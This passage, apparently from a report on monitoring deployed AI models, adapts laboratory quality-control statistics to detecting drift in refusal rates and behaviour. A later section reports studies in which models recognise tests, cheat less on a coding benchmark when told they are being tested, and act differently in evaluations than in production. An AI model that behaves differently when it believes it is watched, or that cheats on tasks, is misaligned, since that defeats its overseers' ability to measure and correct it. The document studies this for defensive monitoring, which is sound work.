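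| Outputs per check | Limit that catches a rise to 5% in 90% of checks | False alarm rate at 4% with that limit | Limit that a rate of 5% exceeds in 0.1% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.4% | 20% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 0.01% | 5.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.97% | Practically zero | 5.07% |

With a million outputs a day, statistical uncertainty hardly affects the limit, which depends almost entirely on the allowable shift. That shift should depend on the behavior being monitored. A rise of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more cases a day, and an operator might tolerate that many extra refusals but not that many extra answers that help someone make a weapon.

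An operator who compares each new baseline with the last one also needs a fixed baseline for comparison. Otherwise, the refusal rate could rise by half a percentage point every month without triggering an alarm.

A large change in a small group can also go unnoticed in the overall rate. If 1% of requests concern medicines and the assistant's refusal rate on them jumps from 4% to 54%, the overall rate rises by only half a point. Li found that pooled charts never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, while separate charts for each topic could. But separate charts bring back the problem of multiple checks. To account for 30 combinations of measure and topic, Li raised the alarm threshold from 10 to 300, which takes about two and a half times as long to reach if the evidence grows by a constant factor at each step.

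### What each mistake costs

In a laboratory, a false rejection delays patients' results while staff repeat the tests, and a missed fault can lead to the wrong treatment. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) turns this comparison into a choice of limit. If B is the benefit of catching a fault and C the cost of a false alarm, staff should act when the probability of a fault exceeds

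1/(1 + B/C).

Its worked example assumes that 1% of runs have a serious fault and that the benefit of catching one is 50 times the harm of a false alarm. Staff should act if the probability of a fault is above 2%. The best rule in the example averages two control measurements and rejects the run if the average is more than 1.47 SD from the mean. It catches 89% of serious faults and rejects 3.8% of good runs, so only about one alarm in five is real.

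The combination of 1-3s and 2-2s rejects 0.6% of good runs but catches only 59% of serious faults. By the paper's figures, the looser limit is better if catching a fault is worth more than about 10 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, while the stricter combination is better if it is worth 5 times as much. Many laboratories aim for a false rejection rate below 1%, but according to the paper, this is optimal only if faults are very rare or missing one does relatively little harm.

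These calculations depend on how often faults occur, which is hard to estimate. Westgard QC says this difficulty is probably the most serious obstacle to knowing whether quality control is cost-effective. An AI operator will often know even less about this frequency, because each new version of a model may fail in a new way.

A false alarm about an AI model may cause a needless rollback, which removes the new version's improvements and may restore old faults. Frequent false alarms also cause harm that the formula doesn't include. Westgard QC's *Basic QC Practices* warns that people stop paying attention after one or two false alarms. If staff start to dismiss alarms, the real detection rate falls even though the chart's power function is unchanged.

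A missed change can do far more harm than a false alarm, especially if it affects safety. An operator can reverse an unwanted rise in refusals within hours, but it can't recall malicious code that the assistant has already written for someone. Rises and falls in the refusal rate may therefore need different limits. For requests that the assistant should refuse, a fall is more dangerous, and a CUSUM can use a lower threshold h for falls because it tracks rises and falls separately.

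### Using one limit to look and another to act

The cost formula also gives a different probability threshold for each response to an alarm. If catching a fault is worth 99 times the cost of a quick look at the data, the operator should look once the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. If catching the fault is worth only as much as a needless rollback would cost, the operator should wait to roll back until the probability exceeds 50%. This difference is a reason to use two-stage alarms, in which a sensitive limit starts an inquiry and a stricter one triggers costly action.

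Westgard QC's *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today* describes a repeat-testing rule for laboratory controls. When a control falls outside 2 SD, staff repeat it once, and they reject the run only if the second result is also outside 2 SD on the same side. With one control, this rule gives a false rejection rate of 0.1% and detects a 2 SD shift 25% of the time. A single 3 SD limit produces more false rejections and detects the shift less often. Staff need the second measurement in only about 5% of good runs.

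The protocol works only if staff stop after one repeat. If they allow up to four repeats and accept the run as soon as a result falls within 2 SD, they will accept 97% of runs with a 2 SD shift.

An operator with 200 hourly charts could use the same idea. The judge would label a small sample of each hour's outputs. When a measure crosses its 3 SD limit, the judge would label a new sample from the same hour, four times as large, and the operator would act only if that sample also crosses its own 3 SD limit in the same direction. This cuts false alarms from 13 a day to about one every eight weeks, with only about 1% more judging. A shift of 2 SD in the hourly sample is 4 SD in the larger one, so confirming such a shift takes about 7.5 hours on average.

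The second sample must contain new outputs, because scoring the same ones again could repeat the original fluke. Even a new sample can't show whether the users, the judge or the model caused the change. A two-stage system can't detect a change that its first stage misses, so the first limit should reflect the harm of a missed change and the second the burden of acting.

Li tried a gradual version, in which a cheap judge scores every output and a strong judge scores more of them as evidence of a fault builds up. This cost 21% to 28% as much as using the strong judge on every output, but it detected faults more slowly. For the faintest faults, it was no better than a fixed sampling rate with the same budget, and the cheapest settings missed most faults.

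Waiting for confirmation is also risky when the harm is irreversible. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists several responses to an alarm, including human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a single feature. If an assistant seems more willing to write malicious code than before, the operator could restrict that feature at the first alarm and restore it if a second sample looks normal.

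## Separating a change in the users from a change in the model

Even a confirmed rise in refusals may come from a change in the users rather than in the model. Laboratories have the same problem with patient-based quality control, where averages shift when the mix of patients changes.

### How patients move the average

A hospital laboratory receives ward samples early in the morning, samples from specialist clinics on set days, and mostly emergency samples at night and on weekends. At the Ankara hospital where Yilmaz and colleagues worked, inpatients had a median creatinine of 75 μmol/L, compared with 66 for outpatients and emergency patients. Duan and colleagues add that vitamin D levels change with the seasons. Each laboratory therefore has its own normal pattern and can't simply copy another's control limits. Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022) write in *Control interno de la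 calidad* that moving averages need a stable population, so they suit red-cell measurements but not, for example, glucose or creatinine in emergencies.

*Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution* measured the effect in 168,957 results from a Beijing hospital. Wards supplied 29% of the samples between 10:00 and 13:00 but 76% at other times of the working day. During the late-morning peak, average CO2 was 0.6 mmol/L higher, and a chart with one pair of limits for the whole day raised false alarms 15 times as often (0.955% of averages, against 0.062% at other times).

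Separate limits for the peak cut its false alarm rate to 0.069%, but the chart then needed an average of 236 results, instead of 109, to detect a 12% upward error at that time of day. The shared limits had detected the error faster because peak averages were already close to the upper limit. They would presumably have been slower to detect a downward error, which the study didn't test.

The requests that users send to an AI model also vary with time and place. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied English-language requests sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. It used a similarity score on which 1 means that two sets of requests are alike and 0 means that they have almost nothing in common. Earlier and later requests scored 0.54 on average, while requests from different places, such as California and Tokyo,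 scored 0.05. Launching a service in a new country could therefore change the mix of requests it receives more than months of ordinary use would.

### Excluding, separating and adjusting

Separate limits for each time of day help only with changes that recur at the same times each day. A laboratory can also leave out the patients who cause most of the variation. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 144 hospital departments by the mean and spread of their creatinine results. It kept the 124 with low means and dropped the other 20, including nephrology and intensive care.

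They then added 5.28 μmol/L to results from one analyzer. A chart of the whole hospital was in alarm for 6.8% of the faulty results and 6.0% of the sound ones, so it hardly reacted to the fault. A chart of the 124 departments was in alarm for 15.6% of the faulty results and 5.0% of the sound ones, or 5.3% and 1.8% with another set of limits. The gain in detection therefore depended on the limits, but with either set the department chart distinguished faulty results from sound ones better than the whole-hospital chart did.

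Excluding a group of users leaves fewer results to average, and the chart cannot show a fault that affects only that group. An AI operator who left out security companies because their requests are unusual would not notice if the assistant stopped helping them.

Keeping a separate chart for each group ensures that every group is monitored. Duan and colleagues describe a study in which splitting inpatients from outpatients improved detection, but they argue that the study overstated the gain because it counted only the patients in the affected group. If one patient in four is an outpatient and the outpatient chart needs 50 results to detect a fault, the analyzer will have produced about 200 results by then, and the true delay is 200 results if the fault affects all patients.

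Like the newer methods described earlier, regression adjustment plots each result's difference from a prediction, so all the results can stay in one chart. If the laboratory predicts 75 for an inpatient and 66 for an outpatient, a creatinine of 80 is plotted as +5 for the inpatient and +14 for the outpatient. A morning with a higher share of inpatient samples then no longer raises the average.

Duan and colleagues' version predicts each result from the patient's age, sex, type of care and diagnosis, together with a moving average of earlier results. They report that it cut the average number of patients affected before a fault was detected by nearly 50% for several tests. Ricós and colleagues say the moving average is the mean of 2,000 patient results. If that mean keeps updating, a lasting fault will gradually become part of the prediction, so the laboratory has to catch it before then.

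### Comparing patients with themselves

A delta check compares a patient's result with the same patient's previous one. Laboratories mostly use it to find mistakes with single samples. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* list several possible causes of a large difference, including a change in the patient's condition or treatment, a diluted sample, or blood from the wrong person. One failed check is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the analyzer, though a run of failures in different patients is more suspicious.

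For their chart of failed delta checks, which they tried on creatinine, Yilmaz and colleagues first worked out how much a result should change between two tests of the same healthy person:

√2 × 2.58 × √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 19%.

Here 2.5% is the analyzer's own variation and 4.7% is the normal variation within a person. The √2 accounts for the two measurements, and 2.58 sets the limit so that 99% of differences fall within it.

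A rise of more than 19% scored +1, a fall of more than 19% scored −1, and any smaller change scored 0. The chart showed the total score for the latest 20 patients as a percentage of 20. It raised an alarm after three values in a row above +35% or below −30%.

The team tested the chart by adding errors of 15% in either direction, starting at 55 points in a week of results. The chart caught 96% of the errors, after a median of 34 patients for upward errors and 29 for downward ones. The median delay was 18 minutes. Without added errors, it raised a false alarm in 8 of the 55 batches, a specificity of 86%. The batches covered about a week's usable results, so that is more than one false alarm a day. The team also seems to have chosen the limits using the same week, which would make the results better than they would be in later use.

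The check removes stable differences between patients, but not changes that many patients share. Even with no added error, 17% of results failed the check, compared with the 1% that the formula implies for healthy people. Many of the hospital's patients were ill, and their creatinine was really changing. The team found no analyzer fault behind any of the eight false alarms and suspected that the patient population had caused them. Fluids given on the wards, for instance, can lower creatinine in many inpatients at once. The method also needs a usable earlier result, which only 58% of outpatients had, compared with 88% of inpatients.

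### Holding the traffic mix fixed

In the earlier example of a change in traffic mix, 5% of requests were sensitive. The assistant refused 42% of those and 2% of ordinary requests, for an overall refusal rate of 4.0%. Suppose the sensitive requests all concern computer security, and a security conference raises their share to 7.5%. The overall refusal rate becomes 0.925 × 2% + 0.075 × 42% = 5.0%. The model has not changed, but a chart with an allowable shift of less than 1 percentage point would eventually raise an alarm.

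Reweighting removes this false signal. The operator measures the refusal rate in each category and combines the rates using fixed shares instead of the current ones:

R* = Σ w_k r_k,

where r_k is the current refusal rate in category k and w_k is that category's share in a reference period. With the old shares of 95% and 5%, R* is still 4.0% in the week of the conference. In effect, each security request now counts for 0.05/0.075, or two-thirds, of a request, and each ordinary one for slightly more than one.

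Reweighting can also reveal a change in the model that a shift in traffic hides. If security requests fall to 2.5% of traffic while the assistant starts refusing 3% of ordinary requests, the overall refusal rate stays at about 4.0%, but the reweighted rate rises to 4.95%.

Small categories make the reweighted rate less reliable. If only 20 security requests arrive in a block, their measured refusal rate has an SD of 11 percentage points. At a weight of 5%, this category alone contributes about 0.55 points to the SD of R*. A kind of request that didn't exist in the reference period has no weight, so the operator has to chart it separately.

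When adjusting for many characteristics at once, regression is more practical than a table of categories. The operator can predict each request's chance of refusal from its topic, language, customer and time of day, then chart actual refusals minus predicted ones. But the prediction must not use anything that the model can change. If a stricter model leads users to send more follow-up messages, adjusting for conversation length could hide part of the change. For the same reason, the software that assigns categories should be given only the request. If it were also given the response, a refusal might cause it to classify an innocent question as a security question.

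### Changes that reweighting misses

The mix of requests can also change within a category. Suppose half of the security requests are about defending a system and half are about attacking one. The assistant refuses 20% of the first kind and 64% of the second, which gives the 42% in the example. If requests about attacking grow to three-quarters of the category, its refusal rate rises to 53% and R* rises to 4.55%, again with no change in the model. Splitting the category would solve this problem, but the operator has to know where to split it, and every split leaves fewer requests in each part.

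Users also react to the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists the user feedback loop as one place where drift can occur. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured such a reaction in an experiment on 1,893 paid participants. Each had at least ten tries at prompting an image model to reproduce a given picture. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had.

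DALL-E 3 users produced closer copies. To find out why, the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 and split the improvement in two. If Q(m, p) is the average quality that model m achieves with the prompts that people wrote for model p, then

Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)].

The first bracket is the effect of the better model on the same prompts, and it accounted for 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model. Participants could earn a cash bonus and could see the target beside each attempt, so everyday users may adapt less or more slowly.

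A real change in refusals could disappear from the chart if users adapt to it. Suppose a new version refuses 52% of the security requests that users used to send, up from 42%, which raises R* from 4.0% to 4.5%. If users learn to reword their requests until the version refuses only 42%, R* returns to 4.0%. The model is still stricter, and users now have to reword their requests to get the same answers.

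### Running the old and new versions together

Because a laboratory can't run last month's analyzer alongside this month's, the closest it can usually get is to compare two analyzers that serve similar patients at the same time. Wei and colleagues divided one analyzer's moving average by another's, so that changes in the patients would largely cancel out. With the 5.28 μmol/L error, this ratio was in alarm for 28.8% of the faulty results, nearly twice as many as the chart of 124 departments, but also for 11.6% of the results without the error.

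When the error was twice as large, the ratio was in alarm for 70% of faulty results and 28% of sound ones, compared with 61% and about 5.5% for the simpler chart. A ratio includes the random variation of both analyzers. Some of its false alarms also occurred because faulty results were still in the average after the inserted error had ended. A fault that affects both analyzers equally, such as a bad batch of reagent, would leave the ratio unchanged.

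An AI operator that keeps the old weights, system prompt and software can do better by running an exact copy of the old system and randomly assigning requests to the old and new versions. Both versions then receive the same mix of traffic, apart from chance, even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. The table gives the refusal rates for the running example, ignoring chance variation.

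| What happened | New version, measured rate | New version, reweighted | Old version, same week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| Security share rises to 7.5% | 5.00% | 4.00% | 5.00% |
| New version refuses 3% of ordinary requests | 4.95% | 4.95% | 4.00% |
| The same, and security share falls to 2.5% | 3.98% | 4.95% | 3.00% |
| More attack requests within security | 4.55% | 4.55% | 4.55% |

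The two versions differ only in the third and fourth cases, where the model has changed. In the last case, the reweighted chart suggests a change, but the comparison correctly shows none.

Comparing the two versions requires a larger sample, since both rates are now uncertain. To detect a rise from 4% to 5% in 90% of comparisons, with a 5% false alarm rate, an operator needs about 9,000 requests for each version. If the operator knew the old rate exactly, 4,400 requests to the new version would be enough. An operator with plenty of traffic can send 5% of requests to the new version, which then needs about 5,200 requests. After the release, the operator can keep the old version running on a small share of traffic as a reference for later alarms.

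The comparison also depends on whether the operator randomly assigns users or conversations. If each user stays with one version, users of the new version can adapt to it, so the comparison measures the model's effect and the adaptation together. Assigning each new conversation separately gives users less chance to adapt to one version, although they may notice that the assistant is inconsistent. If both versions share a component, such as a document search or an input filter, a fault in it will shift both rates and look like a change in the users.

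### Re-running recorded requests

The operator can also send the same recorded requests to both versions of the model, as Jahani and colleagues did with the image prompts. Developers use this test before release, but it can also help explain an alarm afterwards. It works like a delta check in which every request has an earlier result.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, proposes a statistic for such comparisons:

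D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request x, such as answering it or passing it to a person. The paper stresses that a difference is not necessarily a fault, and that D misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

D needs a baseline because even an unchanged model's responses vary. If every security request has a 42% chance of refusal and every ordinary one a 2% chance, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 6% of requests. The operator therefore has to run the old version twice to learn how much disagreement is normal.

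The direction of the disagreements is more informative, and the chart that Yilmaz and colleagues designed uses it. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, the new version refuses 300 that the old one answered and answers 200 that the old one refused. The disagreement rate D is 5%, but the refusal rate has risen by only 1 percentage point. The standard deviation of that difference due to chance is about 0.22 points, compared with 0.29 if each version had received its own random sample of 10,000.

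Re-running recorded requests also has drawbacks. In a conversation, the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer and may make no sense after a different one. Websites and documents that the model consults may have changed since the recording. The operator also has to record what the model received, which isn't always what the user typed. By default, DALL-E 3 had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt without the user seeing it. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, that rewriting erased 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2. If the rewriter had changed, an operator who re-ran the prompts as users typed them could have blamed the image model for the difference.

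### One chart or several

An AI service may run the same model on many groups of servers, just as a large laboratory runs one test on several analyzers. *Impact of combining data from multiple instruments* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2021) simulated four analyzers measuring sodium, with average results between 137 and 140 mmol/L. When one of them began reading 2% too low, a chart combining results from all four needed a median of 1,922 results to detect the fault, while a chart of that analyzer alone needed fewer than 100.

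The comparison may overstate the separate chart's advantage because, as Duan and colleagues point out, the other three analyzers produced about 300 results while the faulty one produced 100. But that total of 400 is still far fewer than the 1,922 results the pooled chart needed. Pooling slowed detection because the three sound analyzers diluted the error and the limits had to be wide enough to cover the differences between all four. The pooled chart's speed also depended on which analyzer was faulty. It caught a 2% upward error within 100 results on the analyzers that averaged 140, but needed 2,910 on the one that averaged 137, which started much further from the upper limit.

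Applying this to servers is an inference, but the earlier block-size figures allow a rough calculation. If a fault doubled the refusal rate of one of 20 equal server groups from 4% to 8%, the overall rate would rise only to 4.2%. A pooled chart with blocks of 10,000 would take more than 100,000 outputs to detect that rise. Separate charts with blocks of 200 would need about 1,120 outputs from the faulty group, or about 22,400 from the whole service. The total number of false alarms would be about the same, because each of the 20 charts covers only a twentieth of the outputs.

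When a fault affects every server, a pooled chart detects it sooner than separate charts do. If refusals rise to 5% everywhere, a pooled chart with blocks of 2,000 detects the change after 8,000 outputs on average. Four separate charts with the same block size need about 11,700 outputs before the first one raises an alarm. An operator can run both kinds but must then divide the permitted false alarms between them.

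The hospital in Ankara uses a pooled chart and breaks the results down by analyzer only after an alarm, which takes staff about five minutes. This saves work, but it misses any local fault that pooling dilutes too much to trigger the alarm. Yilmaz and colleagues call this a major limitation of their study and plan to monitor each analyzer separately.

If each group of servers handles a different region, its refusal rate depends partly on local users, so its chart needs its own limits. If the service instead assigns requests to groups at random, all groups should have the same refusal rate at any given time. A group whose rate differs from the others then has a fault of its own, because a change in the users would affect every group.

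## Fixed test prompts and live outputs compared

The methods in the previous section try to remove the users' influence from live outputs. An operator can avoid that influence by sending the model the same test prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. Laboratories similarly run repeated tests on control material, and the results have sometimes misled them.

### Controls that miss a fault or invent one

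On November 16, 2017, staff at a hospital in Nanjing accidentally began using a new batch of creatinine reagent without checking it against the old one. The two control materials read only 0.3% and 1.0% lower with the new batch. But the median for the 360 patients tested with it was 102 μmol/L, up from daily medians of 61 to 70 over the previous month (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*).

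Staff noticed the fault because several results did not fit the patients' symptoms or earlier tests, and they repeated all 360 tests before issuing any reports. They also measured samples from 20 patients with both batches, and the new batch gave results 34% higher on average. One control read about 135 with either batch, while a patient's sample that read 132 with the old batch read 237 with the new one, so the controls' concentration doesn't explain why they failed to reveal the fault.

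The controls were not commutable. The formal definition of commutability, quoted in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025), applies to a pair of measurement procedures. A material is commutable if its results from the two procedures are related in the same way as the results from ordinary samples. In Nanjing, the two procedures used the old and new reagents. A material can be commutable for one pair and not for another, so a control that has tracked patients' results through several changes of reagent may still fail to do so at the next.

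Control results can also shift when patients' results don't. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2010) compared controls with patients' samples 1,483 times across 661 changes of reagent batch. The two changed by significantly different amounts in 41% of all comparisons and in 57% of those where the control moved by 1 SD or more, so a shift that large was misleading more often than not. In tests for infectious diseases, controls moved by more than 3 SD after 22 of 88 batch changes, which *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* links to false rejections.

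Doubts about controls can lead staff to dismiss real faults. In May 2016 Roche recalled its Australian test for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and kidneys, because results had risen by 15–20%. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one laboratory's control data from before the recall as acceptable, but also mentions ten rule violations that staff had treated as warnings. When the researchers later calculated a moving average of 100 patients' results, they found that it had crossed its limit about two months before the recall.

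Roche then reissued the test with a correction factor of 0.8, which made results about 20% too low. The controls repeatedly fell below their limits this time, but the laboratory had taken those limits from another manufacturer's test and decided only to keep watching. The moving average missed this second fault. Gentamicin levels vary so much between patients that the moving average's 3 SD limits were 40% above and below the mean. Limits that wide shouldn't reliably detect a 15–20% rise either, so the earlier alarm may have been partly due to chance or to a change in the patients.

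An outside scheme that compared laboratories didn't help, because it judged each one against others using the same faulty reagents. Roche users as a group did differ from users of other methods, but laboratories could attribute that to non-commutable samples. An AI operator who compares results only with other customers of the same provider could make a similar mistake.

### The two checks side by side

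Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method*, ran both checks on potassium tests at a hospital in Chengdu. Staff measured two controls once a day, and the researchers averaged each day's roughly 124 patient results. They set limits from six months of data and applied them to the next four months. They counted violations of the 2-2s rule as systematic errors and violations of the 1-3s rule as random errors.

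The controls signaled five systematic errors and three random ones, while the patients' averages signaled nine systematic errors and no random ones. The averages matched four of the controls' five systematic errors, which fell in two episodes, and signaled each episode one day earlier.

These "errors" are rule violations, and the study doesn't report independent confirmation of any fault. If daily averages were independent, chance alone would make them break the 2-2s rule only about 0.1 times in four months, so something probably shifted them, but it could have been a change in the patients. The one-day lead may also amount to only a few hours, because a daily average is complete only at the end of the day and staff measure the next controls in the morning.

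The patients' averages compared well with the control measurements because they included enough results. Single potassium results had an SD of 0.42 mmol/L, so an average of 124 independent results has an SD of about 0.04 mmol/L, the same as that of a single measurement of the lower control.

### Test prompts as control material

With fixed test prompts, a change in the answers can't come from a change in the users. The operator can also run the prompts before a release and include questions with known answers. However, by inference from laboratory practice, the prompts need something like commutability, meaning that when one model version replaces another, behavior on the test prompts should change by as much as behavior on live requests.

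In the earlier example, an instruction to decline questions about drug doses raised live refusals from 4% to 6%. A test set with no dose questions would miss the change, as the controls in Nanjing did. If a tenth of the test prompts were about doses, refusals on the set would rise by 10 percentage points, five times the live increase. The operator can correct this by weighting each subject by its share of live requests, but weighting can't make up for a subject that is missing from the test set.

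The prompts must also pass through the same system prompt, tools and software as live requests. Even a developer's own tests can miss a fault, as Anthropic's did with its coding tool Claude Code (described in a later section).

### When a model recognizes the test

A language model can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

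Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would detect unprompted. The scores also depend on which real conversations researchers use for comparison. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in the ratings.

Ordinary safety and ability tests are much easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

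A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for monitoring if it changes the model's behavior, especially if it affects one version more than another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment in one coding environment, which added a line telling Anthropic's models that they were in a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The upgrade appears to have cut cheating by 46 percentage points with the line and by 23 without it, so an operator whose test prompts resembled the condition with the line would have seen twice the improvement. Peralice describes the results as very tentative, and both conditions were tests rather than live use.

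Anthropic has evidence that such effects are common in its own audits. A judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

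Fixed test prompts can make a model look worse than it is in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

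Kaplan likewise found little connection between talk of tests and changes in behavior. His questions scored about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, but answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. With 100 examples of harmful advice in the prompt, one model mentioned being tested when answering 75% of the questions, yet it gave the same answers as it did with harmless examples. Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides a change, so his results are little evidence of how one would behave.

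An operator can check whether a model mentions being tested more often in tests than in live use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as on deployment prompts, excluding a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tries to find out what lets a model recognise a test. The institute takes tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code and runs them in its test environment. If the task itself looks artificial, the model will probably react to it the same way in real use, so the test result still holds. Cues from the test environment are the bigger problem because users' requests don't contain them.

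### Tests built from recorded conversations

Building a test from recorded requests can make it more realistic and representative. Williams and colleagues cut off real conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. On three measures of test awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

In one comparison, recorded conversations were tested against a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviors whose live rate later changed by at least 1.5 times, the recorded conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The comparison covered only a few categories of forbidden content, but it suggests that difficult prompts can be poor controls, because a model's handling of hard cases may change differently from its everyday behavior.

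The forecasts were less impressive when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than an assumption that no rate would change, and they were no more accurate on average. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Realistic requests are therefore not enough if the tools around the model behave differently in tests than in live use.

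For coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task, the team had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' replies. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool replies and read-only network access, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

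Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Rare behaviors may also not appear in a small set of conversations. OpenAI calculates that a behavior that occurs 3 times in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a set of that size.

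Recorded requests also go out of date. Williams and colleagues suspect they should have used only the most recent traffic. Replacing the set of requests breaks the comparison with earlier results, so an operator should run the old and new sets on the same version of the model before dropping the old set.

### How small a change fixed questions can detect

Kaplan designed his October 2026 instrument so that he could measure its precision. It has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than a task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The instrument also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Another model labels every answer as aligned or not. Because different wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, Kaplan bases his error margins on the number of questions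 rather than the number of prompts.

Each version of a model answered every question twice, to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. When the judge labeled the same answers again, it repeated 98.5% of its labels. Most of the noise came from the models, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

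Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the one that a test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, the smallest detectable change on the self-interest questions was about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with the Llama model, it was 6.5 to 11 points because the answers varied more. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so an operator who can allow a shift of only 1 percentage point would need about 300 questions instead of 30, even in the best case.

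When the instrument detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could still be hidden, using the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For the Qwen model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, that range was about 3 points in either direction with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the version trained on correct advice, so the bound holds only for the settings he tested.

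Averaging over many behaviors can also hide a change. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behavior, training on harmful advice moved the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. An operator should therefore chart each behavior separately. Kaplan tested two small open models that he had changed on purpose, so it is still unknown how the instrument would perform on a provider's update.

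### Checking whether an API still serves the same model

A company that rents a model through an API may want to know whether the provider has replaced it. Comparing one answer with last month's can't show this, because answers vary even when the model stays the same. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model repeat itself, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that never varied would score 0.03 to 0.05. At temperature 0.7, both scored 0.99, so nearly every answer was new. Nicholson compared only wording, so many of the answers counted as distinct may have meant the same thing.

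A statistical test has to compare many answers. Suppose a yes-or-no prompt got 10 yeses in 20 runs last month and 17 in 20 today. The operator can pool the 40 answers and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 20. About 4% of splits produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so this prompt alone is weak evidence that the model has changed.

Using many prompts makes the test far more sensitive. For example, the chance of a yes might rise from 50% to 60% on some of 50 prompts and fall to 40% on the rest. The operator can square the change in each prompt's share of yes answers and add up the squares. The total would be about 2 SD above its usual value with 20 runs per prompt, and about 4 SD above it with 40. If answers are independent, comparing the total with totals from random reshuffles of the answers keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level, however much the model's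 answers vary.

A positive result doesn't show whether the change matters. Even moving a model to other servers might trigger the test, since Kaplan's scores for an unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers. But some changes clearly matter. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

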